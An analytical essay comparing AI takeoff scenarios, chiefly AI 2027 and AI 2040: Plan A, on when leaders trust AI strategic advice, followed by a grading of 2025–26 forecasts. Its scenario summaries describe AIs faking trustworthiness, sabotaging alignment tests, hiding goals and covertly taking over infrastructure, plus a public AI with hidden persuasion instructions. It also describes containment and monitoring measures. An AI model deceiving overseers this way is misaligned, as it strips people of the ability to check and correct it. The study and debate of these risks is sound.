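Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English, and OpenBrain doesn't train it to make that reasoning look good. This makes research much slower, with a progress multiplier of 20 compared with 70 for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people reading its thoughts would notice any substantial plotting. OpenBrain can therefore use it for research without trusting it.

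While OpenBrain trains a weaker model than it had in September, DeepCent catches up. In November the President uses emergency powers to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

Researchers then use Safer-1 to test training methods. They try one, read the AI's reasoning to see which goals it has learned, and try again. In January 2028, this process produces Safer-2, which is transparent and aligned. It is about as capable as Agent-4 was the previous October and is the first of the advanced models that people have good reason to consider honest.

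Safer-3 follows in February. It outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task and is superhuman at giving advice. OpenBrain's CEO runs most of his decisions by it, and the President consults it on geopolitics. Its copies prepare reports in advance on the 100 questions they predict a user is most likely to ask. Leaders therefore come to rely on its advice in the same month that it becomes superhuman at giving it, just after the first good evidence of honesty.

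That evidence is less direct for Safer-3 than for Safer-2. Safer-3 has a more advanced design, and Safer-2 can follow its reasoning, but people no longer can. Their confidence in Safer-3 depends on Safer-2's honesty and on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use.

The President's first big question to Safer-3 shows how hard it is to tell when reliance on AI advice begins. Safer-3 sets out three strategies towards China: do nothing, race hard, or make a deal. It warns that racing could lead to war, possibly nuclear. It also thinks it could reduce the risk of losing control of later AIs if given more freedom to proceed cautiously. The President talks to his human advisers and the committee, then decides to race.

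He uses the AI's analysis but doesn't follow its more cautious suggestions. Under a stricter reading of the reliance test, the date might therefore be June 2028, when American negotiators at a summit with China get AI advice through earpieces and the AIs on both sides in effect steer the talks.

By then the American adviser is Safer-4, a superintelligence that arrives in April. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe it as much better at politics than Bismarck. Alignment researchers can't keep up with its work and disagree about whether it is really aligned. The safety case seems sound, but AIs wrote most of it and most of the tests. The government relies on Safer-4 more than on any other system, although its honesty is the hardest for people to check themselves.

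Safer-4 deserves the trust of the people who control it. When DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, offers it a deal without China's knowledge, it reports the whole discussion to the White House. The public gets a less candid adviser. In May 2028 OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 with undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. The AI advisers on people's phones in 2029 try to answer honestly "except on certain topics".

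The committee also worries about who gets the advice. Every member can read the logs of the others' conversations with the AI, so none can secretly ask it for help plotting against a colleague. In March 2028 the committee gives both major parties equal access to the AI for the election campaign, partly because some members might otherwise alert the public.

Meanwhile, China's leaders trust DeepCent-2, an AI that is entirely misaligned. DeepCent wanted an alignment method that wouldn't slow it down and chose one through wishful thinking. The AI has since produced plenty of convincing evidence that it is trustworthy. When American diplomats warn that it is probably misaligned, the Chinese suspect a trick. They agree to tests designed by Safer-4, the Americans' honest AI adviser, and built and run by older models. The tests find no sign of misalignment. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2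 may have sabotaged them, but fail to convince the Chinese.

### How the endings compare

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic ability | November 2027 (Agent-5) | February 2028 (Safer-3) |
| Good evidence of honesty | Never | January 2028 (Safer-2), but less direct for later models |
| Reliance by senior officials | Early 2028 | From February 2028 |
| Outcome | AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 | People keep control of the American AI |

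In AI 2027, slowing down delays strategic ability by three months but has almost no effect on when officials start to rely on AI. The extra time goes into making the AI honest and checking that the training worked.

In both endings, officials come to trust the AI's strategic advice without waiting years to see how it turns out. Agent-5 wins their trust by manufacturing evidence, while Safer-3 gets it because researchers have read the thoughts of its predecessors and corrected their training. If reading an AI's reasoning can establish its honesty, a government could have good reason to trust an AI adviser much sooner than if it had to judge the AI by results. The slowdown ending depends heavily on this method working, because only about three months pass between the committee's vote and Safer-2. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the work done in those months would take hundreds of top human researchers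 many years without AI.

Lifland told AXRP that the AI 2027 team tried to write an ending that would go well even if two or three months were too short to solve alignment, but struggled to find a realistic one. Even in the slowdown ending they wrote, he said, the people involved could not be very confident that things would go well. January 2028 is best read as the date by which researchers would need to succeed for this story to end well.

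All the dates for trusted advice are also less certain than the date for the superhuman coder. The team has run more than 30 sessions of a role-playing exercise based on the scenario. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the exercise starts in April 2027 because later events are much harder to predict. The AI follows human intentions in some sessions and is misaligned in others. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the progress they describe over 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

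The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, as the course of events they found most plausible. They then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. They recommend neither ending, though they think the committee's choice to slow down is better than its choice to race.

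## How other scenarios order the milestones

Few takeoff scenarios besides *AI 2027* show how leaders come to trust an AI's strategic advice. Most concentrate on how AI takes over research, or work in general, and either leave out advice or assume that the AI is honest or that it isn't. Unlike the rest, *AI 2040: Plan A* and Forethought's work on preparing for takeoff treat the order of the milestones as something governments and companies can change.

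### Accounts with no date for advice

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimated how much more effective compute the more capable AI would need and how quickly the world would get it. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander gives the answer as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. He compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, because the change is continuous but still terrifying.

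Davidson's headline measure doesn't separate coding, AI research or strategy from other work. AI could reach 20% by doing all of a few jobs or a fifth of nearly every job. AI research employs so few people that automating it would hardly change the total, so AI could automate AI research well before or well after it reaches 20%.

The scale ends at AGI, which Davidson defines in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional, either as one system or as many working together. Advising a president is a cognitive task, so AI would match professional advisers by the end of the three years at the latest. But the scale measures only what AI could do, so it doesn't show when anyone would take the advice or have reason to think it honest.

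Davidson's ordering assumes that harder tasks are those that need more effective compute. But strategy may be hard for another reason, such as a shortage of data and feedback, which larger training runs might not fix. Davidson thinks some of his conclusions hold even for people who reject the compute-centric framework. That is plausible for his main conclusion, that takeoff can be both continuous and fast, but it doesn't settle where strategy belongs in the order.

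Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave earlier and more specific dates in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's abstract of the essay. He extended the trends that had taken OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years, a jump he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. Computing power and better algorithms each contributed about half an order of magnitude a year, which together make effective compute about ten times larger every year, or 10,000 times larger over four years. He also counted gains from turning chatbots into agents.

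Aschenbrenner has no separate milestone for coding. In his account, AI can already do an AI researcher's job in 2027, and automated research is under way by about 2028. Hundreds of millions of AGIs automate AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. That implies a progress multiplier of at least 10. This minimum is between the 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland assign to the superhuman coder (SC) and the 25 they assign to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

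The strategists in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay are people. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported his predictions that superintelligence would be America's "most important national defense project" and that poor security would let key AGI breakthroughs leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Officials therefore have to decide how to protect the research and compete with China before superintelligence exists to advise them. Aschenbrenner doesn't say when they would start relying on AI for strategy. He thinks controlling AI much smarter than people is an unsolved but solvable problem, so he doesn't claim that anyone has shown such AI to be honest.

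One objection to Aschenbrenner's comparison with schoolchildren is that GPT-4 might answer exam questions like a good student and still be far worse than one at carrying out a plan that takes months. A trend in exam performance is therefore weak evidence about AI that does research, and weaker evidence about AI that advises on strategy. His partial answer is that AI only has to automate AI research for progress to speed up enormously.

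But that answer makes the order less certain. An AI that designs its successor without help has to plan ahead, coordinate many projects and perhaps anticipate what people will do. Good strategists rely largely on the same abilities. Strategic ability might therefore arrive at the same time as automated research, long before anyone knows whether the AI's advice is honest.

### Stories that assume the AI is dishonest or aligned

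*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), a story by Redwood Research researcher Joshua Clymer, describes AI taking over within about two years of early 2025. Its first models can operate a computer. Their much more powerful successor, U3, emerges from a loop of self-improvement and rapidly automates research and development inside its parent company. AI therefore automates coding and AI research in quick succession, before U3 becomes superintelligent.

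People worry about U3's alignment and can't follow its internal reasoning, but they ignore most of these concerns because of commercial and geopolitical competition. U3 secretly has other goals and pretends to cooperate. Once it is superintelligent, it covertly takes control of its creators' infrastructure. Clymer has no separate milestone for trusted strategic advice. The plot hardly needs one, because an AI that controls the company's computers can carry out its own strategy without persuading a president to adopt it.

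This order depends on U3 concealing its goals and on competition being strong enough that people continue despite the warnings. A sceptic could object that the AI would have to keep hiding its goals through a period of rapid change, and that a single clear failure might make people stop. Daniel Kokotajlo gave one reply in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. He said that an AI that knows it is misaligned might hide this until it no longer has to, so developers lack a quick and reliable way to find their mistakes. His reply explains why warnings could be scarce, but not why people would ignore the ones they got.

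L Rudolf L's "A History of the Future" (2025), which runs to 2040, makes nearly the opposite assumptions. In Alexander's description, which a fan wiki preserves under the title *L Rudolf L*, takeoff is extremely slow and people solve alignment. A slow takeoff gives institutions years to adjust as AI takes over coding, research and other work. If alignment is solved, leaders can worry less about whether their AI is plotting against them and concentrate on whether its advice is good. Rudolf doesn't give a test that an AI must pass before leaders rely on it.

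The main objection to assuming that alignment is solved is that this is the hardest part of getting trusted advice. In defence of the assumption, a writer who wants to explore how AI changes the economy and society can't resolve every technical problem first. But even if alignment were solved, an AI could be perfectly aligned with its developer and still mislead its users. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, for example, the public's AI advisers have hidden instructions.

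*The future of AI* (2025), by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios based on different assumptions, ranging from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. Each has a year-by-year story, and CFG wrote several possible endings. Self-improving AI drives the fastest scenario, so AI research has to be automated early in it. In an AI winter, a superhuman AI researcher might never arrive, although people could still come to rely on AI advice. The scenarios therefore have no single order of the milestones and no common date for honest advice.

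CFG says it chose its five scenarios to test policies against different futures, not to predict one outcome. This is a good use for them, but without a forecast they give readers little help in judging which order is likely. They are also not fully independent of the other scenarios, because CFG gathered informal feedback from existing projects, including *AI 2027*.

### Holding back AI research until 2040

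*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues at the AI Futures Project, deliberately changes the order. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and it assumes that the American government makes wise decisions while other countries behave realistically.

In the AI 2040 scenario, without government action, AI would fully automate AI research in 2030 and superintelligence would arrive the same year. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes a passage that gives the gap between Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and superintelligence as only two months. Under Plan A, AI reaches the level of top experts in 2035 and superintelligence comes in 2040, so the gap is about five years. People spend most of that time learning how to make AI trustworthy.

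Kokotajlo, one of the authors, told Rodriguez and Cox that it would be much better for the world if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last. Plan A can't quite achieve that, because AI at the level of top experts is also good at AI research, but it can stop companies from using that ability to start a runaway cycle in which each AI quickly builds a better one.

The deal begins in 2029, when the United States and China declare their large data centres and pause all new training, while existing models keep running. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that by the end of that year, each side is confident the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Research restarts in 2030 under four principles: slow down whenever safety requires it, publish almost all AI research, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible.

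Publication is meant to weaken the incentive to race, since a company gains less from a better algorithm if its rivals can read about it. Reversibility means getting more of the progress from larger training runs and less from new algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can take back an algorithm once it has spread. Both countries also put the same ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* objected that being first with a new algorithm would still be an advantage, even if everyone could soon copy it. The objection seems right, so the plan depends on the ceiling and the inspections as well as on openness.

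The authors don't recommend waiting much longer than 2040 because they doubt the deal would last. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the deadlines:

- Arms-control treaties tend to collapse, and the American–Russian START treaties lasted only a few decades.
- A country that had hidden about 1.5% of its chips might need somewhat more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion with them.
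- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually someone could train dangerous AI on hardware too small to find.

### How people use AI advice under Plan A

AI advice has a political role in the scenario well before 2040. Alexander admits that readers may wonder why politicians would suddenly start making good decisions. In the scenario, the reason is that today's AI forecasting tools grow into a large set of advisers for voters, politicians and the media. These advisers would help people see where each policy was likely to lead, and ideally convince them that the good policies would work.

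People would also need help just to keep up. Kokotajlo expects AIs to think a hundred times as fast as people. The speed of human thought limits how fast society can change, but if everyone talks to AI assistants, he expects society to change at a pace somewhere between human and AI speed. By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and political factions have broken up and re-formed around new issues. It is hard to imagine leaders handling such a period without asking AI what to do.

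If AI advisers are behind the good policies of the early and middle 2030s, people rely on their advice for several years before anyone can properly establish that it is honest. According to a review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, the public starts pressing companies to train "truthseeking AIs" in 2033, but AI lie detectors become reliable only in 2037 and developers have a standard method for training honesty only in 2038. The chapter for 2039 is called "Beginning to Trust AIs".

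During those years, safety depends on keeping the AIs under control whether or not they are aligned. The AIs run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices, and AIs from rival companies watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to human monitors. These measures could stop an AI from escaping, but they don't make its advice honest. A contained AI could still talk a government into a bad policy, because an adviser's purpose is to affect what happens outside the data centre.

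The danger is real even by the scenario's own account. According to a footnote, the AIs of the pause years would steer the world in a different direction if they could.

Openness would help more than containment here. If outsiders can see how each company trains its AI, it is harder for anyone to give an adviser a secret loyalty. Leaders could also ask AIs from several companies and countries the same question and look for disagreements. But companies that publish their algorithms will tend to copy each other's methods, so their AIs could make the same mistakes, and agreement among them would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

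### What must be shown before people hand over power

Plan A separates taking an AI's advice from giving it authority, and requires much stronger evidence for authority. Alexander's account of the process goes roughly like this:

1. Humans keep the AIs contained, read their reasoning and test the security by trying to break it.
2. They get enough useful work from these AIs to build ones that do alignment research without faking it.
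3. The better AIs put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. In the best case, they design AIs of a new kind whose good behaviour people can prove mathematically.
4. Once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, around 2040, they give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons.
5. The AIs build superintelligence only when they have a method of alignment that works for it as well.

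After the fourth step, AI is closer to a guardian than to the trusted strategic adviser it was in earlier years, but human leaders still run day-to-day policy. For example, if a president ordered a nuclear launch for no reason, an AI would refuse, but the president could still set taxes.

The last step is also a strategic decision that people leave to AI. The story has the AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon after the handover, mostly to keep the plot moving. Alexander writes that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time. This makes sense only if the AIs are honest about how much they know.

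The time these steps would take is very uncertain. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably be too short, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only people did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AIs, each as good as a human researcher and a hundred times as fast, could solve the problem in a few years. They would do 100 billion researcher-years of work every year, although they would make less progress than this number suggests if many of them had to wait for the same experiments. The second step matters so much because this estimate assumes that the AIs are already aligned.

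### Objections to Plan A

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes an objection from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about superintelligence. Soares thinks people working on alignment with AIs are likely to converge on wrong answers. He suspects that the honest answer is to stop trying to build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people wouldn't listen to it. If he is right, proving an AI honest would not be enough, because people with strong reasons to carry on could still reject its advice.

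Soares would prefer a halt to frontier AI development, which the authors call Plan S. The authors reply that a halt would probably break down within a decade or so and lead to another race, and that Plan A lets the pause at expert level continue until alignment is solved. Soares agrees that Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop. Soares and the authors therefore disagree partly about whether leaders would accept bad news from an adviser they had spent years learning to trust.

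The review *Plan A by AI 2040* raises the possibility that an AI might sincerely but wrongly believe it is aligned with people. A lie detector would pass it, since it isn't lying. The reviewer gives lie detection about a 70% chance of becoming reliable in time, and also questions why anyone should expect the AIs of 2035 to keep a bargain. The plan proposes deals with misaligned AIs as a further safeguard, but in its timeline people can't check an AI's promises until two years later.

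Advisers also need good judgment about questions that have no agreed answer. One author, replying to comments on the announcement, accepted that making AIs philosophically competent may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully. The author hopes many people will make progress on this during the extra years they have with roughly human-level AIs. Plan A has tests for honesty but no dated test for wise advice.

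Some readers doubt that AI could stay at the level of top experts for so long. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post thinks that millions of such AIs would produce superintelligence within a few years. The authors' main answer is that inspectors could see the research and prevent large training runs. But the pause would fail if a clever idea made the last step to superintelligence possible with a small amount of hidden hardware.

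Davidson worries about the deal collapsing after years of building data centres. The race would restart with far more computing power than before, and he thinks this could cause a fast intelligence explosion that would not otherwise have happened. The authors want each country to be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal ends, so they would place China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, within easy reach of the rival's military. The reviewer adds that people would also know more about alignment by then, which would reduce the danger. Both would help, but destroying the data centres works only if governments go through with it during a crisis.

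The most common complaint about Plan A is that it won't happen, and its authors mostly agree that it is unlikely. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors gave Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance, while Hamamoto reports a range of 3–15% from a supplement to the scenario. Kokotajlo argues that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

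The same supplement has estimates by Eli Lifland of how much difference policy would make. They start when AI automates coding and end when an AI is capable of taking over the world, and they assume that the government attempts each plan from early 2029. Hamamoto lists the medians:

| Plan | From automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
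| Race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% |
| Domestic regulation, without sabotage of China | about 1.5 years | 45% |
| Sabotage China and use the lead for safety | about 2–3 years | 50% |
| Plan A | about 6 years | 72% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the others in the table. Going from a race to Plan A makes the gap six times as long and almost triples the chance of avoiding takeover. A small amount of extra safety work by the leading company adds 15 percentage points to that chance with hardly any delay, so time can't be the whole explanation, and how people use the gap seems to matter as much as its length.

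### Decisions that come before good advice

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that leaders can't leave every hard problem to a future superhuman adviser, because they will have to make some decisions before one exists. It also argues that people could make useful advisory tools available earlier.

In both of the AI Futures Project's stories, leaders have to make the decision that could give them time to get trusted AI advice before they have any. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee has to vote on Agent-4 before either ending has a superhuman strategist or good evidence that an AI is honest. In Plan A, the president has to propose a deal to China in 2029, four years before the push for truthseeking AIs and eight years before lie detectors work.

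Forethought's approach favours working on tools that improve on what leaders would otherwise do, even if the tools are far from superhuman. A moderately good adviser in 2028 might help with a decision due in 2029, when a superb one is still two years away. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) points out that AI that can automate almost all economically relevant work would also transform how people find facts, do research, make forecasts and spread information. The abilities that make AI useful for informing people can also make it useful for misleading them, so early choices about which tools to build could matter a lot.

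Much of what makes an AI adviser usable, such as test cases and access to confidential information, doesn't come with a better model. A government can prepare these before the best models arrive and then reuse much of the work. This partly answers the objection that nobody can make good AI advice available much earlier, because its quality depends mainly on the general ability of the underlying AI. On that view, a special tool for ministers might be worse than next year's ordinary chatbot.

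A more serious worry is that early tools would lead officials to rely on AI sooner without making it honest any sooner. Officials who got used to asking an AI in 2027 might go on asking its successor in 2029 without checking whether it was honest. Plan A has this problem too, since its advisers become influential before lie detection is reliable. Introducing AI advisers early would therefore be safest if governments tested each new model and kept people who could do the analysis without it.

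### The scenarios compared

The table gives dates from inside each scenario. "No date" means the writers don't treat the step as a separate milestone. Forethought's work is an argument about the order of the milestones rather than a scenario.

| Work | AI automates coding and AI research | Leaders rely on AI for strategy | Good evidence that the advice is honest | What drives the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
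| Davidson (2023) | Somewhere on the way to 100% of cognitive tasks, about three years after 20% | No date | No date | Harder tasks need more effective compute |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | AGI by 2027, automated research by about 2028 | No date | No date; control is unsolved but solvable | AI only needs to automate AI research to speed up everything else |
| Clymer (2025) | Within two years of early 2025 | No date; the AI takes control covertly | Never; the AI only pretends to cooperate | Competition makes people ignore warnings |
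| L Rudolf L (2025) | Gradually, in a very slow takeoff | No date | No test; the scenario assumes that people solve alignment | Slow progress and solved alignment |
| CFG (2025) | Early in an intelligence explosion, perhaps never in an AI winter | No common date | No common date | Different assumptions about progress and power |
| *AI 2027*, race ending (2025) | Coding in March 2027, research by August or September | Early 2028 | Never | AI research speeds up before alignment is solved |
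| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending (2025) | The same | From February 2028 | January 2028, but less direct for later models | People stop to build an AI whose reasoning they can read |
| Forethought (2025) | No date | Some decisions come before superhuman advice | No date | People can bring advisory tools forward |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) | 2030 without a deal; with one, AI matches top experts in 2035 | During the 2030s, with a handover of some authority in 2040 | 2037–2038 | An international deal holds back runaway AI research |

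## How predictions about coding and AI research have fared

Kokotajlo and colleagues made specific predictions in *AI 2027* so that people could check them later. On most measures, AI progressed more slowly in 2025 than in the scenario. But in November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, and on that measure progress appeared to be months ahead of the scenario.

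### Grading the predictions for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo grade a prediction by its "pace of progress", which is how fast something really changed relative to how fast it changes in the scenario. A pace of 1x means reality is on schedule, and 0.5x means it is moving half as fast.

One of the predictions concerned SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The best score stood at 72%, and in the scenario it reaches 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. Measured simply by the distance covered, the pace was

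(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

so AI made about a fifth of the predicted gain. Even at the end of the year, the best score was only 81%.

Percentage points are a poor measure of progress near the top of a test, because the last problems are the hardest and some are faulty. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on SWE-bench Verified had together solved 87% of the problems. To score 85%, one model would have had to solve nearly every problem that any of them had solved.

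The other measures did better, on the whole:

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 80% success | On course for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Close to that course | 1.04x, or 0.66x against the original graph |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Well behind |
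| Computing power | Rapid growth | Rapid growth, but perhaps no larger training run | Mostly on pace |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | Rising from an early-2025 estimate that the group later lowered | About the original estimate for early 2025 by the end of the year | Well behind |

Time horizon has two grades because the group made a mistake in the graph it published with the scenario. Progress looks slow compared with that graph, but it was on schedule compared with a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027. So in early 2026, the measure of coding ability that forecasters relied on most was still consistent with the scenario's date.

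The overall grade was about 65%, but it depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58–66%. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Limiting the weight of computing power makes sense, because a company can buy chips on schedule and still fail to make its AI more capable. In July 2026, with more data, the two forecasters raised the grade from about 65% to about 75% in an analysis they described as preliminary.

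*AI 2027* was published in April 2025 and has takeoff fill the year 2027, so takeoff starts about 21 months after publication and ends after about 32. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those figures become 32 and 49 months, which puts takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. Without that adjustment, a pace of 75% gives August 2027 to about the end of 2028.

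They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. As in the scenario, companies advertised agents as personal assistants in 2025 but few people used them, while coding agents spread quickly. Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $500 million by September. But the race was closer than predicted. The scenario's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the top American companies were at most about two months apart. This matters for the slowdown ending because a company with a smaller lead has less time to spend on safety.

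### The argument about uplift

After the grading came out, one critic pointed to its much worse result for uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI software research, where the pace was only 17%. The critic considered uplift the most important part of the forecast. A takeoff depends on AI accelerating its own development, and benchmark scores and data centres are only indirect evidence of that.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% mostly reflects a revised estimate of where uplift started. To use invented numbers, suppose the forecasters thought uplift was 1.2 in April 2025 and predicted 1.5 by early 2026. They later decide that it was really 1.05 at the start and is 1.25 now. Uplift has then risen by only 0.05 from the original estimate, which is 17% of the predicted 0.3, but by 0.2 from the corrected one, which is 67%.

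They also pointed out that, by the time of the exchange, the leading AI companies were earning more than *AI 2027* had predicted. Kokotajlo argued that revenue is closely tied to what AI can do in the real world. The critic agreed that the figures were extraordinary for such a young technology, but thought they were low for AI as capable as the benchmarks suggested.

The correction about the starting point is a good reason not to read 17% as the speed of AI progress, but it also means that AI was helping researchers less than the forecasters had believed. Revenue isn't enough to determine how much AI helps researchers, because a company can sell many coding agents to banks and shops without its own research going much faster.

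Another reader objected that *AI 2027* combines two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a huge leap afterwards. Accurate predictions in the first story are only weak evidence for the second. Lifland expected useful evidence to appear before the leap, but worried that people would find it too ambiguous to change their minds.

### How other forecasters did

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. They were not a cross-section of experts. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

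| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
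| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench, the test on which Lifland and Jurkovic had based their second method for predicting when a superhuman coder would arrive. That method starts from the point when AI scores about 1.5, and AI had scored only 1.13. This score may understate what AI could do, because it comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks.

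The respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue. This was partly because the starting figure was outdated, as the three companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents also expected revenue only to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast short-term benchmark scores about as well as people who expected such machines later, so these forecasts are a poor way to judge whether a fast or slow takeoff is more likely. Two people can expect the same test scores next year and disagree completely about what the scores mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AI to take decades longer, disagree in this way.

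Most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the public. AI experts were closer but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

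One forecast looked too low within weeks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. That was her median, and her 80th percentile was 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she reported that METR had already measured about 12 hours, half her year-end median, for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in early February. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks to make a precise estimate.

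### Two years of Situational Awareness

Several reviews have assessed Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. Nathan Delisle checked its arithmetic after one year, and Jamie Harris assessed a wider range of its claims in March 2026. A June 2026 scorecard divided the essay into eight predictions and rated three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

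| Prediction | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outdoes college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms each add about half an order of magnitude a year | On track |
| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of his figures |
| Open-source AI falls behind, which gives America a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Open |
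| The American government starts its own AGI project by 2027–28 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives someone a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The predictions that were on track concerned inputs and fairly general abilities. AI had become good at coding by then, but nobody had shown it completing a whole research project without help, so the prediction most relevant to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) remained unresolved. Harris's most generous estimate put revenue at about $60 billion a year, below the roughly $100 billion in Aschenbrenner's sketch.

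The one failure affects his argument about security. He wanted AI companies to guard their algorithms closely because he expected this to keep other countries far behind. By mid-2026, the best Chinese open models trailed the leading private ones by perhaps three to six months. A commenter replied that this gap could still matter in an arms race, and the grader accepted that the verdict depends on reading the prediction broadly. If AI research speeds up greatly, a few months' lead could matter much more than it did in 2026.

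The scorer's own choice of categories and thresholds affects this scorecard as much as the one for *AI 2027*. This scorecard's author did at least publish in advance what would change each verdict. For instance, the verdict on open-source AI would return to "open" if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

### What METR found at Anthropic

All these grades come from public information, but what happens inside AI companies matters most for takeoff. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff investigated this at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's AI for free, mostly to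 analyse the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

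When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure.

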